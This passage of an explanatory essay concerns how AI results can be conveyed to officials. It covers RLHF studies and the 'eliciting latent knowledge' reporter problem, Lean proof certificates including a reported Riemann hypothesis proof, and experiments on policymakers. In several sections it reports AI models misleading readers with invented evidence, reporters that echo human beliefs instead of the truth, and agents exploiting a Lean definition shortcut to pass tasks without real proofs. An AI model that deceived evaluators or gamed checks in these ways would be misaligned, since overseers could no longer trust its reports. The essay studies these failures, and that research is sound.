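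They began with AlphaZero's search, in which the program examines many possible continuations before it moves. They compared the continuation it chose in a position with weaker ones it rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity along each as a list of numbers. They then looked for a direction v in the space of these lists such that

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻,

where z⁺ is the activity at a step of the chosen continuation and z⁻ is the activity at the same step of a rejected one. They preferred directions with few non-zero entries, because these involve less of the network. Each direction was a candidate concept, and the positions that scored highest on it served as examples.

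This produces many useless candidate concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the later journal version, describes how the researchers filtered them using a student network, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero. They trained the student to copy the full program's moves in example positions for each concept, then tested it on new positions that involved the same concept. If the student had not learned to choose the stronger program's moves, they discarded the concept as unteachable.

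According to the 2023 preprint, this filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. A second filter used records of human games to remove concepts already present in human play. The researchers therefore did use information about people, but only about what people already know of chess.

Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. This is encouraging, but four players are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions.

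The student network modelled how a weaker player learns, without any information about human psychology. It was a plausible substitute for a grandmaster because both play chess very well. The method would be harder to apply to the mayor, because an early version of the river simulation would be a worse simulation but would not resemble someone who has never studied hydrology.

The filter also discards whatever the student can't learn. In chess, this loses only a few good moves, but in a flood forecast, a translator that reported only teachable results might leave out the most important one, such as an unusual combination of tide and snowmelt that could break the dam.

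### Training on human approval

Most developers of language models avoid the problem of finding a substitute by using people. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote an argument for its answer. In the other, a model wrote a short program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

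For the reading task, the researchers trained the model in two ways, once with ratings of similar arguments and once with general ratings of chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they used a simple automatic test that imitated how people check programs. The table shows how often people misjudged the models' work, and how often they accepted wrong work:

| Training | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after | Wrong work accepted, before → after |
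|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming, imitation of human checks | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

People approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin to choose between the two answers.

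People spent as much time on the trained models' work as before, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain the decline. Depending on the task, between 71 and 90 per cent of them made more mistakes with the trained models' work. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and came with more convincing invented evidence, and their wrong programs were harder to read.

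The developers had not asked for any of this. Wen and colleagues also found that a method that had detected planted faults in another model did little better than chance at detecting these unplanned ones. The models were small by current standards, and everyone worked under time pressure, so the figures may not apply to a large model and an expert with plenty of time. But a minister with only ten minutes to read a result is closer to the readers in this study than to that expert.

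When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is compatible with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correct answers made solutions harder to judge, because the two results concern different mistakes. Someone who can't follow a solution may reject a right answer as easily as accept a wrong one, while someone persuaded by a bad argument makes only the second mistake and is unlikely to ask for help.

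Replacing people with a machine would not by itself prevent this. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover to earn high scores from the small verifier whether or not its answers were right. They trained it in each round until fewer than 20 per cent of its answers were correct. The main version of the game limits this problem by using known answers to reduce the helpful prover's reward when it makes a wrong answer convincing.

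### The reporter problem

Known answers can't help with questions that people can't answer. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this problem in their 2021 work on "eliciting latent knowledge". They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the people would see nothing wrong. The system might still have predicted the theft, in which case its internal calculations would contain the information that the diamond was gone.

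The people want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they train an extra component, the reporter, to turn the system's internal information into answers. They show it many cases where they are sure what happened, and reward it when its answers match theirs.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. One translates the system's information about the diamond into plain language, and the other reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when people are wrong, such as when the picture is in front of the lens. The training contains no such cases, because the people would have labelled them wrongly.

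More careful labelling only partly solves the problem. Suppose a team of investigators examines some of the recordings and detects a few pictures. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would now fail, but one that imitates the investigators would pass, and it would mislead everyone about any theft the investigators could not detect.

A flood forecast could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the control panel shows the sluice gate as open when it is stuck shut, and the solver has inferred from the flow downstream that it is shut. A reporter trained on hydrologists' answers might say the gate is open, because a hydrologist looking at the panel would say so. The mayor would then hear her hydrologist's mistake repeated by what seemed to be an independent source.

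Earlier in 2021, Christiano considered hiding information about people from the system. A system that has learned to predict people can reuse that ability to answer questions as they would. Without that ability, telling people what its own calculations contain may be easier to learn. This is a separate argument for science-only AI because it concerns the honesty of answers as well as the value of an audit.

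Christiano was doubtful about the idea. Like Kumar and Garrabrant, he expected some information about people to leak in anyway. The training answers would reveal more, because they show how people turn observations into beliefs, and a reporter could learn this from the answers alone. He was also uneasy about a safety measure that works only as long as an increasingly capable system fails to discover certain facts. He preferred methods that would work even if the system had a good model of people, though he was willing to return to the idea if all those methods failed.

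His second objection is serious for a developer who wants a single system to solve problems and answer the mayor's questions, because training it to answer in her terms would teach it about people.

### Separate training for the solver and the translator

As an alternative, Kirchner and colleagues suggested training two models. They would train the first only to find correct answers, and the second to turn the first's working into a justification that people can follow. They thought this might reduce the legibility tax. They also thought it might be safer, because training a model to make its own reasoning look good could teach it to hide its aims.

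Kim and Lee put the suggestion into practice. They first trained a solver to answer school mathematics problems correctly, then kept it unchanged during later training. A translator rewrote each of the solver's solutions for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer. In its misleading role, it saw the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

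The solver answered 57.0 per cent of the test problems correctly, and the translator's versions were correct for 56.9 per cent. The translator changed the final answer in only about two of 1,024 problems. When Kim and Lee trained one model both to solve the problems and to convince the verifier, as in the ordinary game, it answered 22.3 per cent correctly.

The set-up may explain part of that gap. The single model had no chance to reason before it wrote its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its poor result. They used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, noting only that the translations became shorter and more structured. The experiment therefore shows that a translator can leave a solver's accuracy almost unchanged, but it does not yet show that a translator can help a reader.

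For a science-only AI, the order of training is the most useful part of this design. The developers freeze the solver before they train the translator, so no reader's taste can influence the solver's results. The audit of those results also stays independent, even if the translator has a detailed model of the mayor.

This protection does not extend to the translator. In Kim and Lee's experiment, "faithful" means only that the final answer stays the same. A translator could report the solver's 31 per cent chance that the school will flood and still count as faithful, even if it invented the reasons, left out the stuck gate and described the risk as modest.

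Kim and Lee point out in their proof that when the solver is wrong, the faithful translator and the misleading one have the same task, which is to make the verifier accept a wrong answer. The reward they used in practice no longer gives the faithful translator credit for a convincing version of a wrong answer, but it penalises an unconvincing version even more. The translator therefore has little incentive to signal that an answer looks doubtful.

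The results of Wen and colleagues suggest that a translator trained on readers' approval will become more persuasive when it is wrong. If developers instead train it to answer questions about the solver's internal information, they face the reporter problem again. Keeping the translator separate from the solver limits the damage, because the translator can't alter the solver's original results.

### Comparing the report with the solver's file

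Those original results make a second audit possible. The developer can save the solver's file before the translator receives any information about the mayor. The translator then has to link each claim in its report to the part of the file that supports it. An ordinary program can recalculate the numbers and detect errors, such as 31 per cent becoming 13.

A hydrologist has to check the wording, and she may have time for only part of it. If a report contains 40 sentences, four of them misleading, and she checks ten at random, she has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. If only one sentence is misleading, her chance of finding it falls to 25 per cent. It would therefore make sense for her to start with the sentences that bear on the decision, but the translator must not be able to predict which ones she will choose.

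Checking the report's sentences does not reveal what it omits. To find omissions, the hydrologist should start with the file. She could write down the five findings that matter most for the school, then read the report to see whether it includes them. Reading the report first might influence her view of what is important.

A report can also mislead through its overall impression, even if every sentence in it is true. To test for this, the developer could give the report to a few people who know as little hydrology as the mayor and ask them how likely the school and the road are to flood. If they say the road has a 10 per cent chance and the file gives 60, the report has misled them, and the developer can tell without knowing why they misread it.

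As with the transit designs, developers who retrain the translator whenever a report fails will gradually favour misleading reports that the hydrologist doesn't catch. They could reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to decide whether to trust the translator.

The comparison also requires a readable file. Water levels and probabilities are easy to compare with a report, but the internal activity of a network is much harder. The user would need to check that activity if the translator's report were meant to describe what the solver had inferred about the gate. Even an ordinary written solution can be hard to read, because the solver in a split design is trained only for correct answers, and in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues such training made the working largely unintelligible. The hydrologist could then confirm that the translator had copied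 the answer correctly, but not that its explanation matched the solver's reasoning.

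## Results that a computer can check but people cannot read

In mathematics, a solver can supply a formal certificate, which is a proof written so that a small, trusted program can check every step. People can then find out whether the result is correct without following the proof themselves. The proof doesn't have to be readable to pass the check, so a solver could produce certificates without any information about its readers. If certificates worked for every kind of result, a science-only AI might not need an audience model.

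### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians write and check such proofs with programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to check that software worked as intended, according to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Suppose a student wants to prove in Lean that two even numbers always add up to an even number. She first needs a definition: a whole number n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = k + k. She then states the theorem, that if m and n are even, so is m + n. Her proof starts from the numbers a and b for which m = a + a and n = b + b. It proposes a + b as the number that makes m + n even, and uses the ordinary rules of addition to show that

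(a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b).

Lean's kernel, a small part of the program, then checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or Lean's basic axioms. It rejects the proof if any step fails, whether a student or a language model wrote it and however convincing it looks. The student doesn't have to prove the rules of addition, because they are in Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that have already passed the same check.

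A user who has no proof yet can type the word "sorry" in its place and carry on, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains. A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics states one of the most famous in a single line:

`theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry`

The line of Lean that states the Riemann hypothesis is short because Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, already contains the definition. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind that definition. Proving the hypothesis in Lean requires replacing "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, with a proof that the kernel, Lean's proof checker, accepts.

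### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is a function of complex numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only on the line where the real part of the number is 1/2. If this hypothesis is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof.

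Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with the company's model, Claude. He published a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper that a person could read. Even Alpöge was relying partly on the computer's check. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he acknowledged in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

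The next day, two organisations certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They were the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof.

Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains that the checkers first compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. A perfect proof of a slightly different statement would have been worthless. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland also ran a tool that confirmed the code proves the five claims it is supposed to prove, including a more general version of the hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026)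 reports that he looked for hidden assumptions too. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and this proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

The other checks concerned the steps of the proof. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Dozens of people independently built the library and obtained the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. To guard against malicious code, the checkers worked on an export that records the steps of the proof but cannot run as a program. They also used several checking programs by different developers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Mint reports that two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

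*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that one extra check, a second run of the whole export through Lean's official kernel, was still under way on 22 November. The completed checks had found no errors.

At one line a second, a person would need about 200 days without a break to read the code, while the fastest checker took a little over three minutes. Mathematicians were sure of Alpöge's proof even though they could not read it. The usual process, in which mathematicians read the proof themselves, can be much slower. On the same day as Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil published a readable 940-page rival proof, written without AI by Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford. Superinteressante reports that another mathematician had spent months examining it, and that many experts were still reserving judgement because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed.

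Computer certification alone does not win the Clay institute's prize. The institute requires a solution to be published and generally accepted, and waits at least two years after publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

### Shortening and explaining the proof

Alpöge said in his statement that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many news outlets repeated the figure as fact. On 23 November he said it had been a joke and apologised for the reaction to it, according to Techno-Science's *Hipótese de Riemann* (2026).

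The code was far longer than necessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that was meant to be more readable and one of about 76,000 lines. Both prove the same results, and the 76,000-line version also passed independent checks. Formal proofs are unusually safe to shorten because a program can check after each change that the proof still works, which is not possible for a summary of a medical trial.

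Even 76,000 lines of code do not explain the proof to a reader. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began writing a guide to it with the help of several AI models. The second version had 265 pages, and a central step still depended on 13 assumptions that the guide did not prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that he later set out the basic argument in 15 steps. The article also describes two longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, that relied heavily on AI and that no one had fully reviewed.

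On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note that explains part of the argument. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), which still treats the 250,000 pages as real, describes her reasoning. Holtz considers a weighted sum over certain prime numbers, evaluated only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). She proves that if an average of this sum stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis must be true, because a zero in the wrong place would push the sum past the limit. She doesn't prove the hardest part, that the average does stay below the limit, and refers readers to the Lean proof for it. A mathematician can learn from the note why the limit matters but must rely on the certificate for the rest.

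### What a certificate leaves to people

A kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, natural numbers start at zero and subtraction cannot go below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a reservoir never loses more water than it gains. If he uses these numbers to write "inflow minus outflow is never below zero", the kernel will accept a proof even if the reservoir is running dry, because no natural number is below zero.

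An AI system trained to pass the check may find such loopholes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a case in which Lean accepted a group of AI agents' solutions to 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition, although the solutions contained no real proof. It also cites an audit that found hundreds of faults in collections of Lean problems, including statements that were true only because their conditions could never be met.

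Checking the statement takes much less reading than checking the proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean files from OpenAI's August release and found that people needed to read only 0.263 per cent of the material to judge whether the statements were right. But the reader still has to be an expert. One statement concerns von Neumann algebras, a specialised branch of mathematics, so its reader must know both that field and Lean.

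As checking programs improve, most of the remaining doubt will probably be about whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose two independent checkers each have a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting a proof, and the chance of a mismatch between statement and claim is one in 200. The chance that both checkers are wrong is one in a million, so a mismatch is 5,000 times as likely.

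The Riemann proof had an advantage here, since the definition was already in Mathlib before Alpöge and Claude began. A developer could require people to write the formal statement before the solver starts, so that the solver couldn't choose an easier statement that merely resembled the right one. But this rule wouldn't help with a discovery nobody anticipated.

A certificate also doesn't cover any prose that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that a written proof can be wrong even when the Lean version is correct, if the two don't match. Someone who checks the code and then learns the argument from the text may learn a wrong argument, even though the theorem is true.

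A certificate also does not show that a result is worth having. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that machine-made proofs become mathematics only after people extract the ideas, criticise them and connect them to what they already understand.

### Certainty without understanding

Some mathematicians would accept a proof that nobody understands. At a panel discussion reported by Physics World, a speaker named He thought the benefits of leaving people out of the process might outweigh the disadvantages, because "I really want to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis". A correct proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis would also be useful even if nobody understood it, because mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and the proof would establish them all.

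Other mathematicians think this misses most of the value of a proof. *ai for mathematicians* (2025) recounts that Kevin Buzzard, who has led work to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, wants machines to explain what makes proofs work as well as prove theorems correctly. His own project shows why people can have one without the other. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude completed it in eleven days with about 14 million lines of code. Mathematicians had understood the proof of Fermat's theorem for decades, so the certificate made them more certain of it. With the Riemann hypothesis, they had to look for the argument after they were already certain of the result.

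In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) had warned in August that this might happen soon. He describes five stages in solving a problem: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI and proof assistants speed up the first two most. Tao expects checked proofs to accumulate faster than people can explain them, and explained proofs faster than people can absorb them.

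He also thinks a proof can be written too smoothly. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful step or an apologetic remark, and these show readers where to slow down. A machine can remove these signs, leaving a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. If so, ease of reading should not be a translator's only goal.

For now, the more common complaint is that machine proofs are hard to read. Superinteressante reports that the mathematician Youness Lamzouri gave up on a paper by Claude after two hours. One of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in 49 pages. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on the subject horribly written, and some weeks later said he had summarised the argument in half a page. The summary was presumably for specialists, who could fill in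 the missing steps, and a minister would understand it no better than the original. But it suggests that much of the proof's length came from the way the model wrote it, not from the difficulty of the idea.

Some evidence suggests that machines approach proofs differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*, an ancient Greek textbook. AI proofs from separate runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs, measured by which earlier results they cited. Changing the prompt didn't remove the difference. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) suggests that proofs could become even less readable, because training rewards them for passing the checker and not for being legible. Kirchner and colleagues saw a model's solutions become less readable when they rewarded it only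 for correct answers to school problems.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, make a more philosophical objection. They argue that a proof is special because a mathematician can, in principle, check it herself without trusting anyone. To do that, she must be able to understand the proof and share it with others. If she accepts the Riemann hypothesis because a program verified 17 million lines of code, she is trusting the program and the people who built it. The objection explains well what mathematicians want from a proof, but it gives no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

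The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Holtz's note appeared 12 days after the Lean code, and the certificate made her work easier because she could leave the hardest step to it without worrying that the step might be false. People can come to understand a result after a computer has checked it, if enough of them want to do the work. That was likely for the most famous problem in mathematics, but is much less likely for the hundreds of obscure results in a bulk release.

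### What a certificate can do for an official

Most officials could never check a mathematical proof themselves, so they lose little of what De Toffoli and Duede want to protect. An official who once relied on the opinion of two referees can now rely on programs that anyone, including the developer's competitors, can rerun. She can do this without following the proof or giving the solver any information about herself.

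This works well for claims about software, which Lean was originally designed to verify. Suppose a town buys a program to control its two sluice gates, and the developer supplies a certificate that the program never orders both gates to shut when the river is above 3.8 metres. Once an independent engineer confirms that the formal statement means this, the mayor can rely on the claim, even if the proof is a million lines long. A solver could not have learned to get a persuasive but faulty argument past the kernel, because the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid. In this narrow case, the audit is about as independent as Kumar and Garrabrant would want.

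But the certificate covers only the program. If a gate is stuck shut, the program may correctly order it to open and the town may still flood. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which applies Lean to building mathematical models from measured data, likewise notes that people still have to judge whether a theorem's assumptions make scientific sense.

A certificate for a dam would depend on many such assumptions. It might prove that the wall will hold if the concrete is as strong as the records show, the rock beneath it has no hidden cracks, and the river never exceeds a certain flow. Suppose there are six independent assumptions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. If one were false, the dam might still hold, but the proof would no longer be a reason to think so. An official who heard only that a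 computer had proved the dam safe could easily think its safety was certain.

Someone must also decide what "safe" means before anyone can write the theorem. A wall that withstands the worst flood in 100 years may fail in the worst flood in 1,000, and a proof checker cannot determine which standard the town should pay for.

Even less of a claim about a drug can be proved. A kernel could certify that a statistical method gives false positives in at most 5 per cent of trials when researchers assign patients at random and record the results correctly. It couldn't check whether the patients took their tablets, whether the clinic recorded every side effect, or whether the people who will use the drug resemble those in the trial. Regulators need inspectors, medical records and further trials to check these things.

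Writing such a claim formally can still be useful, because the theorem must include every assumption its proof needs. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* notes that the process can help authors find assumptions they had missed. For the dam, the assumptions would form a list of things to inspect, but someone would have to translate it from Lean into words the mayor could understand before she could use it.

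## What officials and other decision makers do with the results they receive

A mayor who receives a correct and readable report may still do nothing with it because she doesn't believe it, lacks the money to act on it, or has no department whose usual work it fits. The volunteers in most experiments on graphs and explanations faced none of these obstacles. Economists have run experiments with real officials, and some of these economists later checked what the officials' governments had done.

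### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues recruited officials at conferences held by Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. In the first experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, predicted how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then bid lottery tickets to see the result of a real study. On average they offered 45 of their 100 tickets, which the researchers valued very roughly at $36.

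Officials who saw a result moved their own estimate about a third of the way towards it. For example, an official who expected a gain of 0.42 standard deviations, which was the average, and then read about a study that found 0.10 would typically end up at about 0.32. For scale, the researchers told the officials that an extra year of high school in Brazil goes with a gain of 0.2. But about 28 per cent of officials did not change their estimate and 15 per cent moved away from the result, though they could answer only in steps of 0.1, which may have distorted some of these responses.

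The second experiment tested whether presenting a result to officials affected policy, and it covered 1,818 mayors at a conference in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A Brazilian presenter showed a sample letter, summarised several trials without jargon or statistical tables, and handed out a printed brief. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the towns 15 to 24 months later.

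About 32 per cent of towns in the comparison group used reminder letters. Attending the session raised that figure by an estimated 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could be from roughly zero to 21 points. This estimate applies to mayors who attended. Only 38 per cent of those invited did, which implies that use was about 4 points higher across all invited towns than in the rest. Tax officials' beliefs about the letters also became more accurate, so the information seems to have spread beyond the mayors.

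The session relied on a lot of knowledge about its audience, all of it supplied by people. The researchers had interviewed and surveyed 60 mayors about their worries, which included tax revenue. They picked a policy that was cheap, uncontroversial and within a mayor's power. Hjort and colleagues suggest that mayors rarely look up such studies themselves because they don't know where to find them, don't read the language or can't follow academic writing. If so, publishing more studies in their original form would have done little for these towns.

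But no group of mayors received the same studies in their original form, so the experiment can't show how much the presentation contributed. Hjort and colleagues also accept that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well.

### Good news and wide margins of error

Officials in the first experiment gave more weight to larger studies, though less than the difference in size seems to justify. Suppose that a study's reliability depends only on its number of participants, n. An ideal learner who gives the study a weight of π and her earlier belief a weight of 1 − π should then choose π so that

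π / (1 − π) = variance of her earlier belief / variance of the study's error.

The variance of the error is inversely proportional to n, so the ratio on the left should grow in proportion to n. A study in Colombia had 1,420 participants and one in Jamaica had 130, so the ratio should have been 10.9 times as high for the Colombian study, but it was only 1.8 times as high. It should have been 37.9 times as high for a national study in the United States as for a small one in Michigan, but it was only 5.4 times as high. The officials may have trusted the small studies too much, the large ones too little, or both. They also gave no more weight to studies from Colombia and Jamaica than to American ones, even though Brazil is closer in income to Colombia and Jamaica than to the United States.

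Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar weakness in experiments run with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers, development practitioners and researchers who saw the results of programme evaluations responded relatively little to the width of the confidence intervals around the estimates. In *Variance neglect*, Vivalt notes that people might also neglect other kinds of variation, such as disagreement between studies.

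A translator can report uncertainty honestly by printing the interval beside the estimate, but officials may give the estimate the same weight as they would without the interval. Stating the consequence, for example "the programme may well have no effect", might work better, but someone would have to test this on officials.

Vivalt and Coville also found that people changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Hjort and colleagues tested for the same pattern and didn't find it, but their estimate doesn't rule it out. Officials gave bad news a weight of about 0.31 and good news a weight 0.02 higher, and the margin of error on that difference runs from about −0.11 to 0.15. The two studies also had different kinds of participants, since most of the Brazilians in Hjort and colleagues' study ran or represented small towns.

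Before seeing any evidence, the policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's study expected better results from development programmes than the practitioners and researchers did. They were also more certain of their expectations, although they said they knew less about the programmes. People who report results may therefore face strong opinions even from readers who are unfamiliar with the subject.

### Two aids for comparing programmes

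The clearest evidence that presentation matters to officials comes from *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022). Toma and Bell asked people to put a value on government programmes with different impacts. The officials were 192 federal employees from 22 American agencies, surveyed in 2021 (Office of Evaluation Sciences, *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*).

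Toma and Bell measured sensitivity as an elasticity, the percentage by which the value an official places on a programme rises when its impact rises by 1 per cent. An official who valued programmes strictly in proportion to their impact would have an elasticity of 1. The federal employees had an elasticity of 0.33. If that figure holds over a large change, an official who thinks one programme is worth $1 million would value a programme with twice the impact at only $1.26 million.

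One decision aid showed programmes side by side, and another combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. Together they raised the officials' elasticity by 0.20, to 0.53, so the second programme in the example would be worth $1.44 million. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* also reports that among members of the public, who started at 0.21, the side-by-side display added 0.25 and the combined figure added 0.17.

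A program could produce the side-by-side display without information about how officials think, as long as someone specified which programmes were real alternatives. For the combined figure, someone must also decide how much one feature counts against another, for instance whether helping many people a little is better than helping a few people a lot. This is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described. An official who would weigh the features differently needs to see them separately as well.

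The aids made officials respond more strongly to the reported impact, which is an improvement only when the report is right. If a machine-generated estimate of a programme's effect is too high, officials who respond more strongly to it will overspend by more. People who used the aids were also more likely to feel certain of their valuations, and experiments on overreliance have shown that confidence can rise even when accuracy does not. In addition, the officials were answering a survey and did not have to justify a real budget.

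### American cities that had run their own trials

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied officials who did have budgets and routines. With help from a national "nudge unit", 30 American cities had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their communications with residents, such as rewording a letter. The trials ran from 2015 to 2019 and involved 67 city departments, according to a policy brief by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024). The researchers later asked whether the cities had kept the changes.

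The cities adopted 27 per cent of the tested changes, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) reports that cities adopted 25 per cent of the changes with a negative trial estimate, meaning that the new version seemed to do worse than the old one.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a communication the city already sent. If a department tests a new sentence in its annual tax letter and likes it, a clerk can leave the sentence in the file for next year, whereas someone has to remember to order and send a new postcard. DellaVigna and colleagues call this organisational inertia. The cost of printing does not seem to explain the pattern, because in a 2022 working paper DellaVigna, Kim and Linos also found it for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They also found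 that experts and practitioners had expected the evidence to matter more than it did.

Cities were not randomly assigned to use old or new communications, so the two kinds of trial may have differed in other ways. Even so, poor reporting is unlikely to explain the low rate of adoption. The departments had taken part in the trials, which concerned their own residents, so a clearer summary would have told them little they didn't already know.

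The Brazilian mayors, by contrast, heard about something most of their towns weren't doing, and they had the authority to order it themselves. This may be why information alone had some effect there. The difference also suggests that a useful report would name the existing letter, form or weekly meeting that a result could change. This is part of the reader's stakes and circumstances. A solver doesn't need to know it, and a clerk in the department could tell a translator in a sentence.

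### Testing a briefing written by a machine

These experiments all used research done by people, and the mayors in Brasília heard the findings from a person at a conference run by an organisation they trusted. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether officials would trust the same findings more or less if they knew that a machine had produced or summarised them.

A direct test would give some officials an AI-written briefing designed for them, some a plain summary of the same result and some a briefing by a human adviser. Researchers could adapt the design of *What policymakers want* (2026), a study from Harvard's People Lab. Respondents saw tables describing the evidence for two programmes and said which, if either, they would recommend for pilot testing or for full use. The study varied details in the tables, such as the cost, the number of participants and whether the evidence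 came from a focus group or a randomised experiment. A new test could vary the author of the briefing in the same way.

Such a test should include some results that are wrong. Otherwise, a briefing that persuaded officials to adopt everything would look like a success.

Measuring what governments do afterwards is much harder than measuring recommendations. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 340 departments in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 27 to 37 per cent. DellaVigna and colleagues had 67 in all. Even with 1,818 towns, Hjort and colleagues could only just distinguish their effect from zero, partly because most of the mayors they invited didn't come.

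### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

In the summer of 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states AI-based forecasts of the local start of the monsoon, when continuous rain begins. A farmer who sows after the first showers can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows, and one who waits too long has a shorter growing season.

The two weather models behind the forecasts came close to being science-only AI. They had learned from records of the atmosphere, and their training didn't mention planting. Knowledge of farmers entered the project at other points:

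| Step | What the team had to know about farmers | Where the knowledge came from |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to forecast | They change their plans when they learn when the rains will start | Earlier field experiments |
| Defining the start of the monsoon | Dry spells kill young crops, and farmers discount rain in April and May | Agronomic research and focus groups |
| Training the weather models | Nothing | – |
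| Choosing among the models | Sowing much too early risks the crop | The researchers |
| Setting the standard to beat | They notice whether the rains have begun | An assumption, combined with rainfall records |
| Writing the messages | How they understand probabilities | Focus groups and tests with farmers |

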